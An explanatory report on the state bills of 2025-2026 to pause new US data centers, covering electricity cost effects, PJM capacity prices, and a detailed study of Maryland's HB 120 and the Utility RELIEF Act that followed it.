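# State bills to pause new data centers in the United States, early 2026

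## What the bills proposed and how six states came to consider them at once

Between October 2025 and February 2026, legislators in six American states filed bills to temporarily ban new data centers, a measure usually called a moratorium or a pause. A data center is a building or campus full of computer servers, with the power and cooling they need. Democrats led the bills in Vermont, Georgia, Virginia and New York, and Republicans led those in Maryland and Oklahoma. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026.

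On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for large data centers for up to a year. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service report (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), identifies New York as the first state to impose such a pause. The state's legislature had passed a broader act in June, an amended version of its February bill, but that act was still awaiting Hochul's decision in December.

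### Data centers and megawatts

Data centers range from a closet of servers in an office to groups of warehouse-sized buildings. Some of the bills covered all of them, while others set a threshold based on power demand in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a million watts, and it measures the rate at which a facility uses electricity at a given moment, not its total use over a year.

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) equates 100 MW with the electricity needs of roughly 80,000 US households. A 100 MW supply running every hour of the year delivers 876 million kilowatt-hours, and the report assumes an average household uses 10,566. The US Energy Information Administration's *How much electricity does an American home use?* puts the 2022 average at 10,791, which gives nearly the same result. At the same rate, 50 MW would supply about 40,000 households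 and 20 MW about 16,000.

These equivalents assume that a data center runs at full power all year, and few do. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centers use around half of the connection capacity they request, though they warn that good records are scarce. A center with a 20 MW connection may therefore use about as much electricity in a year as 8,000 homes. The drafters who set thresholds still based them on maximum demand, and they had some reason to, because utilities have to plan for the few hours a year when total demand peaks.

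The choice of size threshold hardly affects the largest projects. In June, the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) described five proposals in New York of 180 to 635 MW, all above the highest threshold in any of the six states' bills. The choice matters for mid-sized facilities, which a 20 MW threshold covers but a 100 MW threshold exempts. Analysts usually apply "hyperscale", the industry's word for the largest class, only to sites above 100 MW, though Hochul's order starts at 50 MW.

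Artificial intelligence is the main reason the facilities have grown. Ordinary computing runs on central processors, and in early 2025 the data center models drew 150 to 350 watts each. AI work relies on graphics processors, which can draw 350 to 700 watts, and training a model keeps them close to that maximum for long stretches. The Congressional Research Service reports one measurement in which eight of these chips trained a large model for eight hours and used 62 kilowatt-hours, about what a household uses in two days. The largest models need far more chips, which exchange data at high speed, so it helps to put them on one site. One 2025 estimate put the power draw for training a single large model at 25.3 MW, enough by itself to cross New York's proposed threshold. The chips turn that power into heat, and cooling uses roughly 40 percent of a typical center's electricity.

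Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers used 4.7 percent of US electricity in 2024 and project a share of 11.8 percent by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. Their report came out in June 2026. Legislators drafting bills the previous winter had an earlier report, which projected 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. Both forecasts depend on how many announced projects get built. Lawson and colleagues cite an investment bank's finding that only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity due in the next year or two would come online on schedule.

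### The approvals a project needs

A developer needs permission from several bodies before opening a data center, usually starting with the county or city. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026) lists the main local decisions. A rezoning changes which uses the law allows on a piece of land. A special exception or special use permit allows one particular use there. A site plan fixes the layout, and building permits follow.

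State agencies regulate data centers' effects on air and water. They often do so by applying federal laws such as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act under delegated authority, as Lawson and colleagues explain. Backup generators are a common reason a data center needs an air permit, and the developers of one project near Massena, New York, plan to install 316 diesel ones.

The developer separately files a request with the utility to connect to the grid, and the utility studies whether the new load would endanger supply at peak hours. If it would, the developer must wait for new lines or power plants, which typically take several years longer to build than the data center. The state's utility commission, which sets utility prices and rules, can attach conditions for very large customers. Some developers plan to avoid the wait by generating their own power on site. But Lawson and colleagues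 cite an industry database in which only a quarter of planned capacity would rely on such plants, and in mid-2026 barely 2 percent of that on-site power was running.

A legislature can step in at any of these points because states, rather than the federal government, regulate most of the electricity business and give counties and cities their powers over land. The simplest method is to forbid local governments to approve new data centers. Virginia's bill took that form, as did the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1012* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2026) covered all new state and local permits. The Maryland General Assembly's *Moratorium on Construction of New Data Centers* (2026) combined a ban on approvals with a direct ban on construction. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to a temporary moratorium on AI data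 centers* (2026) would have made it illegal even to prepare a site or operate a finished facility.

In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, used the grid connection as a means to pause data center development. He ordered the pause to last until every data center seeking to join the state's main grid had been audited.

The stage at which a pause applies also determines which projects avoid it. Georgia's sponsors exempted any permit issued before July 1, 2026, so a developer who got one before then could have built during the pause. New York's sponsors included applications that were already pending.

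### How a state bill becomes law or dies

Each of the six legislatures has two chambers, and a bill must pass both in the same form. The official record of Maryland's House Bill 120 shows the usual steps. Delegate Fisher and three colleagues pre-filed the bill, meaning they submitted it before the session opened, on October 24, 2025. At the first reading, on January 14, the House sent it to the Environment and Transportation Committee, which scheduled a public hearing for February 3. A committee can then amend the bill, recommend it to the full chamber, vote it down or, as often happens, do nothing. The Vermont General Assembly's record for its pause bill lists only the first reading and referral to the Senate Finance Committee on January 6.

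Many of the rest fail because they miss a deadline. In many states, a bill must pass its first chamber by a set "crossover" date to remain under consideration. Oklahoma's bill went to committee on February 3 and never crossed over. BillTrack50's *SB1488* (2026), a page on a commercial bill-tracking service, lists it as dead on May 14.

A committee can also carry a bill over, holding it for the next year's session instead of passing or rejecting it. Virginia's House Rules Committee did this by voice vote on February 6, two weeks after the bill's introduction, according to FastDemocracy's *Local approval of data centers; temporary moratorium* (2026). Carrying a bill over lets members set it aside without opposing it on the record. Legislators in Georgia and Vermont did not have that option because 2026 was the second year of their two-year sessions, and bills still in committee at the end expired.

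A bill normally needs only an ordinary majority to pass a floor vote. Maryland's needed three-fifths of all members elected to each chamber because its sponsors wrote it as an emergency measure, to take effect immediately.

A bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. In some states, including Georgia, it can also become law without a signature. Legislators can override a veto, but this usually takes two-thirds of each chamber (three-fifths in a few states), so a governor can block a bill that has ample support. On April 24, 2026, Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed the first statewide data center pause to pass a legislature. Vermont's Senate voted 26 to 3 for a bill to regulate rather than pause data centers, and the House approved it on a nearly unanimous voice vote. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it on May 28, according to *Governor Scott Vetoes Bill Protecting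 Vermonters from Unchecked Data Center Development* (2026) by the Conservation Law Foundation, which had backed the bill and criticized the veto.

### From tax breaks to pauses

For years, most states that dealt with data centers tried to attract them, usually by exempting servers and other equipment from sales tax. The exemption is worth a great deal to owners because they have to replace the machines every few years. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers have a working life of five years. In return, states hoped for jobs and for local tax revenue like that collected by Loudoun County, Virginia. But the cost of the exemption grows with the industry. McWard (2026), an analyst at the National Conference of State Legislatures, told Vermont lawmakers in February that it was approaching $1 billion a year in some states.

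Fisher and the other sponsors of a pause in Maryland took their definition of a data center from the section of the tax code that grants the state's existing exemption for data centers.

By early 2026, legislators in several states had proposed cutting tax breaks for data centers. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) listed one Georgia bill to end the state's exemption immediately, others to end it around the start of 2027, and another to stop issuing new certificates for a year. Oklahoma and Virginia also had bills to end or narrow their tax breaks. So in three of the six states, legislators could consider pausing new data centers and cutting their tax breaks in the same session. South Dakota's legislature, however, had a bill to create a new exemption.

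MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, counted more than 300 data center bills in over 30 states in the first six weeks of 2026, already more than in all of 2025, when it counted more than 200 in over 40 states. The count covers state bills on any data center subject, from electricity prices to tax breaks, including bills that never got a hearing. The six-week figure overstates the yearly pace because legislators file most of their bills when sessions open in January.

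The other count, in Bernard's (2026) *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, sorts state and congressional bills by purpose. Of 308 bills from the few years up to summer 2025, about 98 (32 percent) would have created or enlarged incentives. Of 473 bills in the 2026 legislatures, some of which had begun sitting in early 2025, about 54 (11 percent) would have done so, and a good number of those rewarded developers for reducing harm, for instance by bringing new power sources. Bernard tracks bills for an environmental justice group, and deciding what counts as an incentive takes judgment, but a drop from a third to a ninth is too large to be explained by how the bills were sorted.

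Few of these bills passed. Bernard found 47 enacted or adopted by the end of July 2026, none of which was a statewide pause. Of the 47, 16 imposed new regulations on data centers and 9 cut back existing incentives.

### The order in which the bills arrived

All the bills except Maryland's appeared within five weeks, largely because most legislatures convene in January. New York had also set a precedent in 2022 by imposing a two-year pause on permits for certain cryptocurrency mines. Assemblymember Anna Kelles, who led that effort, sponsored the Assembly version of the state's 2026 bill. Cities and counties had begun pausing data centers in 2025, and by late February Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont was calling for a national halt, as Connecticut Public's *Concern over big data centers is growing* (2026) reported.

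The bills show little sign of being based on a shared template. Their definitions, size limits and end dates differ from state to state, and only Georgia's two bills closely match each other. The second of these is the Georgia General Assembly's *Data Center Impact Assessment and Development Moratorium Act of 2026* (2026).

| First public step | Bill | Lead sponsor | Size covered | When the pause would end |
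|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2025 (pre-filed) | Maryland HB 120 | Fisher (R) | Any | When the legislature requires new data centers to sit beside gas or nuclear plants, with added generation to match |
| January 6, 2026 | Vermont S.205 | White (D) | Over 100 MW of new load for AI | July 1, 2030 |
| January 2026 (announced; introduced February 2) | Oklahoma SB 1488 | Sacchieri (R) | 100 MW or more | November 1, 2029 |
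| January 16, 2026 | Georgia HB 1012 | Romman (D) | Any | March 1, 2027 |
| January 23, 2026 | Virginia HB 1515 | Shin (D) | Set by a definition in the tax code | When utilities have met all pending data center connection requests, or July 1, 2028, if earlier |
| January 28, 2026 | Georgia HB 1059 | Jackson (D) | Any | December 31, 2028 |
| February 6, 2026 | New York S9144 | Krueger (D) | 20 MW or more | 90 days after new state rules, due no sooner than three years after the act took effect |

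Other states soon joined them. In early March, States Newsroom's *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026) reported that at least 11 states had pause bills, according to a count by the watchdog group Good Jobs First. By June 8, the Rockefeller Institute of Government counted 14, adding Maine, Minnesota and Pennsylvania. Such lists are more reliable for the number of states than for the details of the bills. The institute's table omits the first of Georgia's two bills, and MultiState described New York's pause as lasting "up to three years" when three years was the minimum.

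## How a new data center can change other customers' electricity bills

Nearly every sponsor of a pause cited electricity bills. A new data center can raise or lower other customers' bills by changing what the local utility has to build and by changing prices in the regional wholesale market. State utility commissions oversee the utility's charges, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees most wholesale markets. A state can therefore protect households from a utility's building costs and still leave them exposed to wholesale prices.

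### How a utility divides its costs

A utility usually has a monopoly in its territory. When it builds a power line or a power plant, it adds the cost to its rate base, the value of equipment that customers have not yet paid off. Each year the commission lets it collect enough to cover depreciation on that equipment, a return for investors, and running costs such as fuel and repairs. The commission then splits the total among customer classes, typically households, businesses and industry, and sets prices meant to raise each class's share.

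The cost of neighborhood wires is easy to assign. A very large data center connects at high voltage and does not use them, so there is little reason to charge it for them. Power plants and long-distance transmission lines serve everyone, and utilities have traditionally pooled their cost. Utilities usually divide the pooled cost using measures such as each customer class's demand at the hour when the whole system peaks, according to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026). If a utility expands this shared system to serve one data center, other customers can end up paying for part of the expansion.

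Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $200 million a year for plants and lines. Its customers use 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so it must collect 10 cents per kilowatt-hour on top of fuel to cover those costs. A new data center then adds 500 million kilowatt-hours a year, which is what a 57 MW facility would use running nonstop. The example assumes for now that every kilowatt-hour carries the same charge.

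| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Electricity sold (kWh) | Fixed cost per kWh | Yearly share for a household using 10,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $200 million | 2.0 billion | 10 cents | $1,000 |
| Existing plants and lines have room for it | $200 million | 2.5 billion | 8 cents | $800 |
| It needs $40 million a year of new equipment | $240 million | 2.5 billion | 9.6 cents | $960 |
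| It then closes early | $240 million | 2.0 billion | 12 cents | $1,200 |
| It needs $100 million a year of new equipment | $300 million | 2.5 billion | 12 cents | $1,200 |

Other customers break even when the new equipment costs $50 million a year, which is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the data center uses, the same as the old average. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, derive a similar condition for a whole power system: average prices fall as long as serving the new demand costs less than the current average and new capacity can be built.

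The formula for dividing costs can determine whether other customers' bills rise or fall. In the $40 million case, a charge on every kilowatt-hour makes the data center pay $48 million, more than the cost it added. If the commission instead divides costs by demand at the peak hour, when the other customers together draw 400 MW and the data center draws its usual 57 MW, the data center pays an eighth of the total, or about $30 million. The others then owe $210 million instead of $200 million, or 10.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. This formula favors a data center that runs steadily over households that all turn on their air conditioners at once, because the data center uses more electricity relative to its demand at the peak.

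### How forecasts raise prices in PJM

In much of the country, utilities buy some or all of their power in a wholesale market. PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale market for 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Of the six states, only Virginia and Maryland are in PJM.

PJM pays power plants for the electricity they generate and for promising to be available when demand peaks. It buys these promises, known as capacity, in an auction, normally about three years ahead. PJM first forecasts peak demand, including demand from data centers not yet built. Plant owners offer capacity at various prices, and PJM pays the same price to every plant it accepts. Extra demand therefore raises the price of all the capacity PJM buys, including what it buys for households.

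New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) reports that the capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. It would have risen further in the three later auctions without a temporary cap. The July 2026 auction closed at the cap of $325. PJM (2026) values the 138,318 MW bought in that auction at $16.4 billion. Customers will pay less than that, because some utilities own plants or hold long-term contracts and do not pay the auction price for that capacity.

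Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, attributes $6.3 billion of that sum, or 38 percent, to data centers. For the last four auctions combined, it estimates the data center share at $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent, the trade outlet Utility Dive reported in July. Much of this money is for data centers that do not exist yet. Of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centers in the previous auction, held in December 2025, about $6.2 billion was for facilities not yet built, Utility Dive reported.

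Those forecasts can be badly wrong. PJM planned to buy an extra 6,800 MW to cover a capacity shortfall. In November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might need as little as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large users (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). High prices have not brought much new supply. Power Magazine reports that the July auction secured only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity. New Jersey's investigators attribute the reluctance to invest partly to uncertainty about how many data centers will be built.

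Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts PJM's average wholesale cost at $116.53 per megawatt-hour for January through July 2026, and estimates that data centers account for $10.48 of it, or 9 percent, through the capacity market. That is about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $110 a year for a household with average US consumption if suppliers passed it on evenly. The estimate leaves out any effect of data centers on the price of energy itself or on transmission (Utility Dive, 2026).

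PJM's wholesale cost rose by about $37 per megawatt-hour from the same months of 2025. Energy prices account for $24 of that, so data centers do not explain most of the increase, at least through their effect on capacity costs. The monitor attributes 45 percent of the first-half rise in energy prices to penalty prices that apply when power lines exceed their limits, and another 35 percent to more expensive fuel. Violations of the line limits increased most on 500-kilovolt lines, primarily during a January storm.

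### Did data centers drive up household rates in 2025?

The New York State Senate's February bill included a finding that household electricity rates rose 13 percent nationally in 2025, "largely driven by the development of data centers." The bill cites no source for this. Such a rise would be much faster than in recent years. Watten and colleagues calculate that average rates for all customers grew 5.2 percent a year from 2021 to 2024, slightly less than core consumer prices.

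The second half of the claim is hard to reconcile with the monitor's estimate. If a household paid about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 13 percent rise would add about 2 cents. Through the capacity market, data centers added about 1 cent in 2026 in PJM, which covers about a fifth of Americans and does not include New York. Averaged over the country, that is about 0.2 cents, a tenth of the claimed increase. Effects on energy prices and in other regions would add to it, but they would have to be several times larger than the capacity effect to make "largely" true.

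The bill also cites a Bloomberg analysis in which 70 percent of the places where wholesale prices rose were within 50 miles of significant data center activity. This doesn't show that data centers caused the increases, because data centers and people both cluster near cities and major power lines, where prices can rise for other reasons.

However, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2025) found that, up to 2024, states where electricity use grew tended to have smaller price increases. The steepest increases were in the Northeast and on the West Coast, and wildfire costs were a major cause in California. The pattern does not prove that new demand lowers prices, because large users may choose states where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap.

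To get around that problem, Watten and colleagues needed a factor that affects where data centers are built but does not otherwise affect electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947, because fiber-optic cables often run along those highways and data centers are built near the cables. After adjusting for population and economic output, they estimate that a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4 percent. They also found no sign that households were generally subsidizing business and industrial customers.

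The size of that effect is doubtful. It shrinks by half when the analysis covers only 2019 to 2024, and it disappears in a version based on year-to-year changes. Highway mileage may also reflect how spread out a state's people are, which affects the cost of power lines. Two of the paper's three authors work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities. But even the simpler comparisons in the paper show no increase in household prices from data centers. In Virginia, where data centers use more than a fifth of the electricity, prices rose at close to the national average rate.

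These results are weak evidence about PJM bills after 2024, because the data end that year and customers did not start paying the ninefold higher capacity price until June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages could reverse the effect. Manufacturers have a backlog of orders for gas turbines, transformers are hard to get, and tariffs have made solar panels more expensive. If new supply costs more than the old average, the invented utility moves from the 8-cent row of the table toward the 12-cent row.

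*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) simulated 371 announced projects in Texas with a combined demand of 38,900 MW by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. Wholesale prices accounted for 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges for 32 percent. Texas has no capacity market, so the wholesale effect came through the price of energy. Building gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents, while leaving data centers out of the group that shares transmission costs raised it to 1.87 cents. The totals assume that developers build everything they have announced, which is unlikely, but the breakdown suggests that a rule about who pays for new transmission lines would address only the smaller part of the increase.

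### What a large-load tariff can protect

A large-load tariff is a separate set of prices and contract terms for very large electricity users. It is mainly meant to stop a utility from building for a customer who never arrives, uses less than promised or leaves early. The customer typically reserves a fixed amount of power for a fixed term. It then owes a minimum bill covering most of that power, whether or not it uses it. If the customer closes or cuts back, it owes an exit fee covering some or all of the remaining minimum payments. The utility may also demand a deposit or guarantee in case the customer cannot pay.

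In the invented example, the data center needed $40 million a year of new equipment and normally paid $48 million a year. Suppose its contract sets a minimum bill of 80 percent of that payment, or $38.4 million a year, and an exit fee equal to the minimum bill for every year left on the contract. If the data center closes, the other customers owe $201.6 million a year, instead of the $240 million they would owe without those terms. Their fixed cost is about 10.1 cents per kilowatt-hour rather than 12, which is close to where it started.

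This protection lasts only as long as the contract. Lines and power plants can serve for decades, and if a data center leaves after 15 years, the other customers pay whatever cost remains. That cost will be smaller by then because depreciation reduces the rate base. Minimum bills also discourage developers from reserving far more power than they need, which is common and makes utilities' forecasts too high. Watten and colleagues list Kansas, Michigan and Delaware among the states that have pursued minimum bills or long-term contracts.

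Tariffs do much less to protect other customers from higher wholesale prices. New York's February bill would have ordered the state's utility commission to make data centers pay every cost of serving them, including increases in wholesale power, capacity, natural gas and oil prices. To do this, the commission would have to estimate what each price would have been without data centers and divide the difference among the data centers. In PJM, no state commission could do this alone, because a Maryland household's capacity charge depends partly on data centers in Ohio and Virginia.

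Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from such increases. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. Monitoring Analytics wants data centers to contract for their own power plants, and wants PJM to hold a separate auction with 15-year contracts for those that cannot. Other customers would then no longer pay for capacity that PJM bought because of a mistaken forecast of data center demand.

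In a September letter to Maryland's consumer advocate, PJM said it had asked FERC for permission to leave new large users out of the auction's demand calculation unless they bring their own capacity. The change would start with the auction planned for December 2026. The advocate's letter, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, 2026), had warned of excessive prices and noted that data centers were finding it harder to get local approval. In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone the auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026). They said going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

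## Maryland: a Republican bill to halt construction until data centers bring their own power

Maryland's House Bill 120 (HB 120) would have stopped data center construction until the legislature passed a particular kind of energy law. Delegate Mark Fisher, the lead sponsor, is a Republican from Calvert County, home of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant. The co-sponsors, Brian Chisholm, Matt Morgan and Kathy Szeliga, are Republicans from Anne Arundel, St. Mary's and Baltimore counties, according to The BayNet's *Temporary Pause on Maryland Data Centers*.

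### A ban with one way out

The printed bill is barely two pages long. It would have barred anyone from building a data center in Maryland and barred state and local bodies from approving proposals for one. It exempted only projects that already had every federal, state and local permit they needed, so a developer still waiting for one air permit would have had to stop. It set no minimum data center size and no end date.

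The ban would have lapsed once the General Assembly enacted a law with two requirements. Every new data center would have to be co-located with, or built beside, a new or existing natural gas plant, nuclear plant or small modular nuclear reactor. Developers would also have to add generating capacity at that plant that "meets or exceeds the data center's power needs." A 300 MW data center could therefore open beside an existing nuclear plant only if about 300 MW of new capacity were built there too. The sponsors did not define "power needs," so it is unclear whether a center that peaks at 300 MW but averages 200 MW would have to add 300 MW or 200 MW.

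Passing the law would have ended the ban, even if nobody had built a power plant yet. Until then, the ban would have applied even to a developer who offered to build a gas plant alongside a data center. A law that let data centers rely on solar panels and batteries, or that exempted small ones, would not have ended the ban.

HB 120's pause would have given developers, and the counties and unions that wanted their projects, a strong reason to press legislators for a co-location law. The weakness of this design is that a legislature willing to require co-location could do so directly, without a ban. The sponsors did not ask for time to study data centers, and the bill has no link to the study Maryland already had under way. Legislators had ordered that study in December 2025 by overriding the governor's veto. State agencies and the University of Maryland's business school were to assess the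 industry's environmental, energy and economic effects by September 1, 2026.

Fisher's record also suggests that the bill was meant to get power plants built rather than to keep data centers out. In 2024 Fisher drafted one of the Maryland General Assembly's *Amendments to SB 1*, on contracts for a nuclear plant to supply a data center directly. Fisher (2025) wrote to a House committee on behalf of Calvert County's delegates to support a bill on negotiated payments that data centers there could make in place of ordinary taxes. By 2026 Fisher was also challenging how the county handled such projects. In response to concern about data center talks, Fisher proposed a bill to stop Calvert's commissioners from signing secrecy agreements with private companies (The BayNet, 2026).

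### What the legislature's analysts found

The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) on HB 120 does not estimate what the ban would have cost. The department found no direct effect on state or local budgets but expected significant indirect effects, including on tax revenue. The size of these effects would depend on how long legislators took to pass a co-location law. Some small businesses would have lost work on data centers, while others might have avoided harm from them.

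The analysts thought the bill might lower electricity rates if it reduced the cost of power plants, transmission and energy for data centers that brought no supply of their own, but they could not reliably estimate by how much. They also relayed a warning from the Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, that developers might build elsewhere in PJM, in which case Marylanders would still pay part of the cost.

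The People's Counsel also identified a gap in the state's existing protections. The Next Generation Energy Act of 2025 required utilities to write a large-load tariff, but only for customers with a demand of at least 100 MW and a load factor (average demand as a share of peak demand) above 80 percent. Many data centers below 100 MW could still raise other customers' costs.

### The hearing

Thirty people and organizations registered a position for the committee hearing on February 3, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026). Nineteen opposed the bill, five supported it, three wanted amendments and three offered information only. Among the opponents, business groups, building trades and the Maryland Municipal League wanted data centers to go ahead. Six other opponents were environmental groups, and those that gave written reasons objected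 to the gas and nuclear condition rather than to a pause.

Written testimony published by the Maryland General Assembly shows that this condition lost the sponsors support from environmental groups. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group with 40,000 members in Maryland, wanted an immediate moratorium but urged the committee to reject this one because it would encourage new gas and nuclear plants. Nature Forward opposed the bill on behalf of a coalition of more than 40 groups, arguing that solar power and batteries were cheaper and faster to build. ShoreRivers, which works to protect rivers on the Eastern Shore, backed a pause but said it would oppose the bill unless the sponsors removed the incentives for fossil fuels.

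The Science Policy and Diplomacy Group at Johns Hopkins, which spoke for its members and not the university, asked the committee to delete the co-location exit and pass a plain statewide moratorium. It doubted that a neighboring plant could always meet a large data center's peak demand. Co-location would also not reduce the need for cooling water, which the group said could reach 5 million gallons a day at a large site. The group cited a study that estimated the health cost of air pollution in six Maryland counties at $54 million a year. Nature Forward, which used the same study, said the pollution came from diesel backup generators at data centers in northern Virginia. The estimate therefore does not measure the harm from a gas plant.

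Brandon Russell, a resident of St. Mary's County, also wanted to delete the exit and keep the ban until the state had finished its study and acted on the recommendations. Amendments like these might have won over many of the bill's environmental opponents, but they would have made it a different bill from the one its sponsors proposed.

Maryland Legal Aid, a nonprofit law firm for low-income residents, testified in favor at Fisher's request. It described clients who had to choose between paying for utilities, groceries and rent, and said data centers without their own power would push rates higher. The firm described the bill as requiring co-location, but HB 120 would only have banned construction until a second law imposed that requirement. The Maryland Episcopal Public Policy Network also supported the bill but warned that new gas plants would seriously challenge the state's clean energy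 policies.

The Data Center Coalition (2026), the industry's national trade association, told the committee that a ban would send a bad signal just as new projects were arriving. It cited a report by the consulting firm PwC, which credited the industry with 7,780 direct jobs in Maryland in 2023, or 40,560 including those supported by suppliers and workers' spending. These figures measure the existing industry, which the bill would have left alone, rather than the effect of a pause. The coalition also said that each data center job supports six others, but its Maryland figures imply about four.

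The building trades were more concerned about future work. The Mid-Atlantic Pipe Trades Association, which represents 10,500 plumbers, pipefitters and other workers, said a ban would stop local governments from negotiating labor agreements and community benefits with developers. A regional carpenters' council made the same argument, partly in the same words, which suggests a coordinated campaign. The Municipal League objected that towns that want a data center would lose the right to approve one.

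NAIOP Maryland, a commercial real estate association, made the most specific criticism of the drafting, saying the definition would cover small server systems in ordinary office buildings. That is doubtful, since the definition describes buildings used to house computer systems that handle "large amounts of data," but it would clearly have covered small stand-alone data centers. NAIOP also pointed out that small and medium-sized data centers could not afford to build beside a power plant. The law needed to end the ban might therefore have kept them out permanently and left the market to companies such as Amazon and Google.

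The People's Counsel, David Lapp, took no position on HB 120 in testimony filed with the Maryland General Assembly. His office agreed with the bill's principle and had itself recommended that data centers bring their own generation. But it noted that PJM forecast only modest growth in Maryland's electricity demand through 2045, with almost all of the new data center demand in other states. In 2024 and 2025, PJM had advanced nearly $12 billion in regional transmission projects, driven mainly by data centers in northern Virginia. Maryland customers would pay about $1.3 billion of that, plus a return to the utilities. HB 120 could not have reduced those charges, and a pause confined to Maryland would have prevented only a small part of the costs that worried the bill's supporters.

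### What Maryland enacted instead

The Maryland General Assembly's history of HB 120 lists no committee vote, and the bill expired when the session ended on April 13. As an emergency measure, it would have needed votes from 85 of the 141 delegates to pass the House, where Democrats hold a large majority.

On February 13 the same committee received the bill that became the state's main energy law of the year, the Maryland General Assembly's *Utility RELIEF (Reducing Energy Load Inflation for Everyday Families) Act* (2026). Its sponsors included the House speaker and the committee's chair, Marc Korman. Delegates rejected two amendments from Fisher, by 98 votes to 35 and 97 to 36. The final bill passed the House 105 to 27 and the Senate 35 to 11 on the session's last day, and Governor Wes Moore signed it on May 12. The Maryland House of Delegates' roll call shows that all four sponsors of HB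 120 voted no. They may have had reasons unrelated to data centers, because the act also changed rules on energy efficiency, rooftop solar and nuclear power.

DeMarco (2026), in *Every Single Thing in Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act of 2026*, describes its main provisions for data centers:

- The large-load tariff now starts at 25 MW and a load factor of 60 percent, which brings in many of the sites that the People's Counsel had said the 2025 law missed.
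- If PJM assigns the cost of new capacity to data centers, utilities must pass that cost on to them.
- Large users must join a state registry and disclose their expected energy and water use, their backup generators and any duplicate connection requests for the same project elsewhere in the region.
- They must also pay at least $1,000 per megawatt of peak demand toward help for low-income customers. For a 100 MW data center that is $100,000, a minor expense.

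The act also rewards data centers for bringing their own power. Unlike under HB 120, participation is voluntary and the new capacity must be clean, which rules out the gas plants HB 120 would have accepted. The capacity can come from batteries, generation without emissions, or programs that pay customers to cut demand or supply stored power at busy hours. A developer who adds clean capacity equal to 80 percent of the data center's peak demand moves ahead of other data centers waiting to connect. At 100 percent, the developer also gets a decision within 12 months and may pay for its own substation to save time.

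DeMarco's guide, published on the website of a climate group that had opposed HB 120, presents the clean power incentive as a substantial gain. Food & Water Watch (2026) disagreed, saying the act as a whole would encourage gas and nuclear plants for data centers. Moore told reporters that data centers would now pay for the grid upgrades they need, according to Capital News Service's *Battles over data centers intensify in the state house and communities* (2026). A state can control those costs, but whether data centers also pay for the capacity bought on their behalf still depends on PJM.

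The Maryland Tech Council (2026) reported that a separate, stricter bill died in committee. It would have required detailed public reporting and made every county and municipality write zoning rules for data centers. The registry gives the public only combined, anonymous figures until a project is running.

The act contains one outright ban, on data centers in certain development districts of Baltimore. The ban is in section 14-134 of the Real Property Article, the number Fisher and the co-sponsors had proposed for their statewide ban. The act's data center provisions do not require co-location, so HB 120's ban would have remained in force if that bill had also passed.

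Another co-location bill, the Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Co–Location Energy Innovation and Reliability Act* (2026), or HB 799, was before the same committee. It was a new version of a 2025 bill, not a companion to HB 120, and had five different sponsors. It would have ordered the utility commission to write rules for off-grid power plants that serve a neighboring data center, and exempted those plants from some fees and renewable energy requirements. It would not have required any data center to use one, so passing it would not have ended Fisher's ban. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services warned that the exemptions might conflict with the commission's power, under the 2025 energy act, to charge such arrangements for costs they shift to other customers.

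### The counties act on their own

On July 7, the council of Prince George's County, which is not Fisher's county, approved a two-year pause on new data center development, AFRO reported. The sponsor was the council's chair, Krystal Oriadha, a Democrat who wanted a permanent ban and called two years a compromise. A plan to turn the closed Landover Mall into a very large data center had set off protests in the county, according to Inside Climate News' *Maryland County Adopts a Two-year Moratorium on Data Center Development*. One member voted no because of the pause's length and others abstained, The Banner reported.

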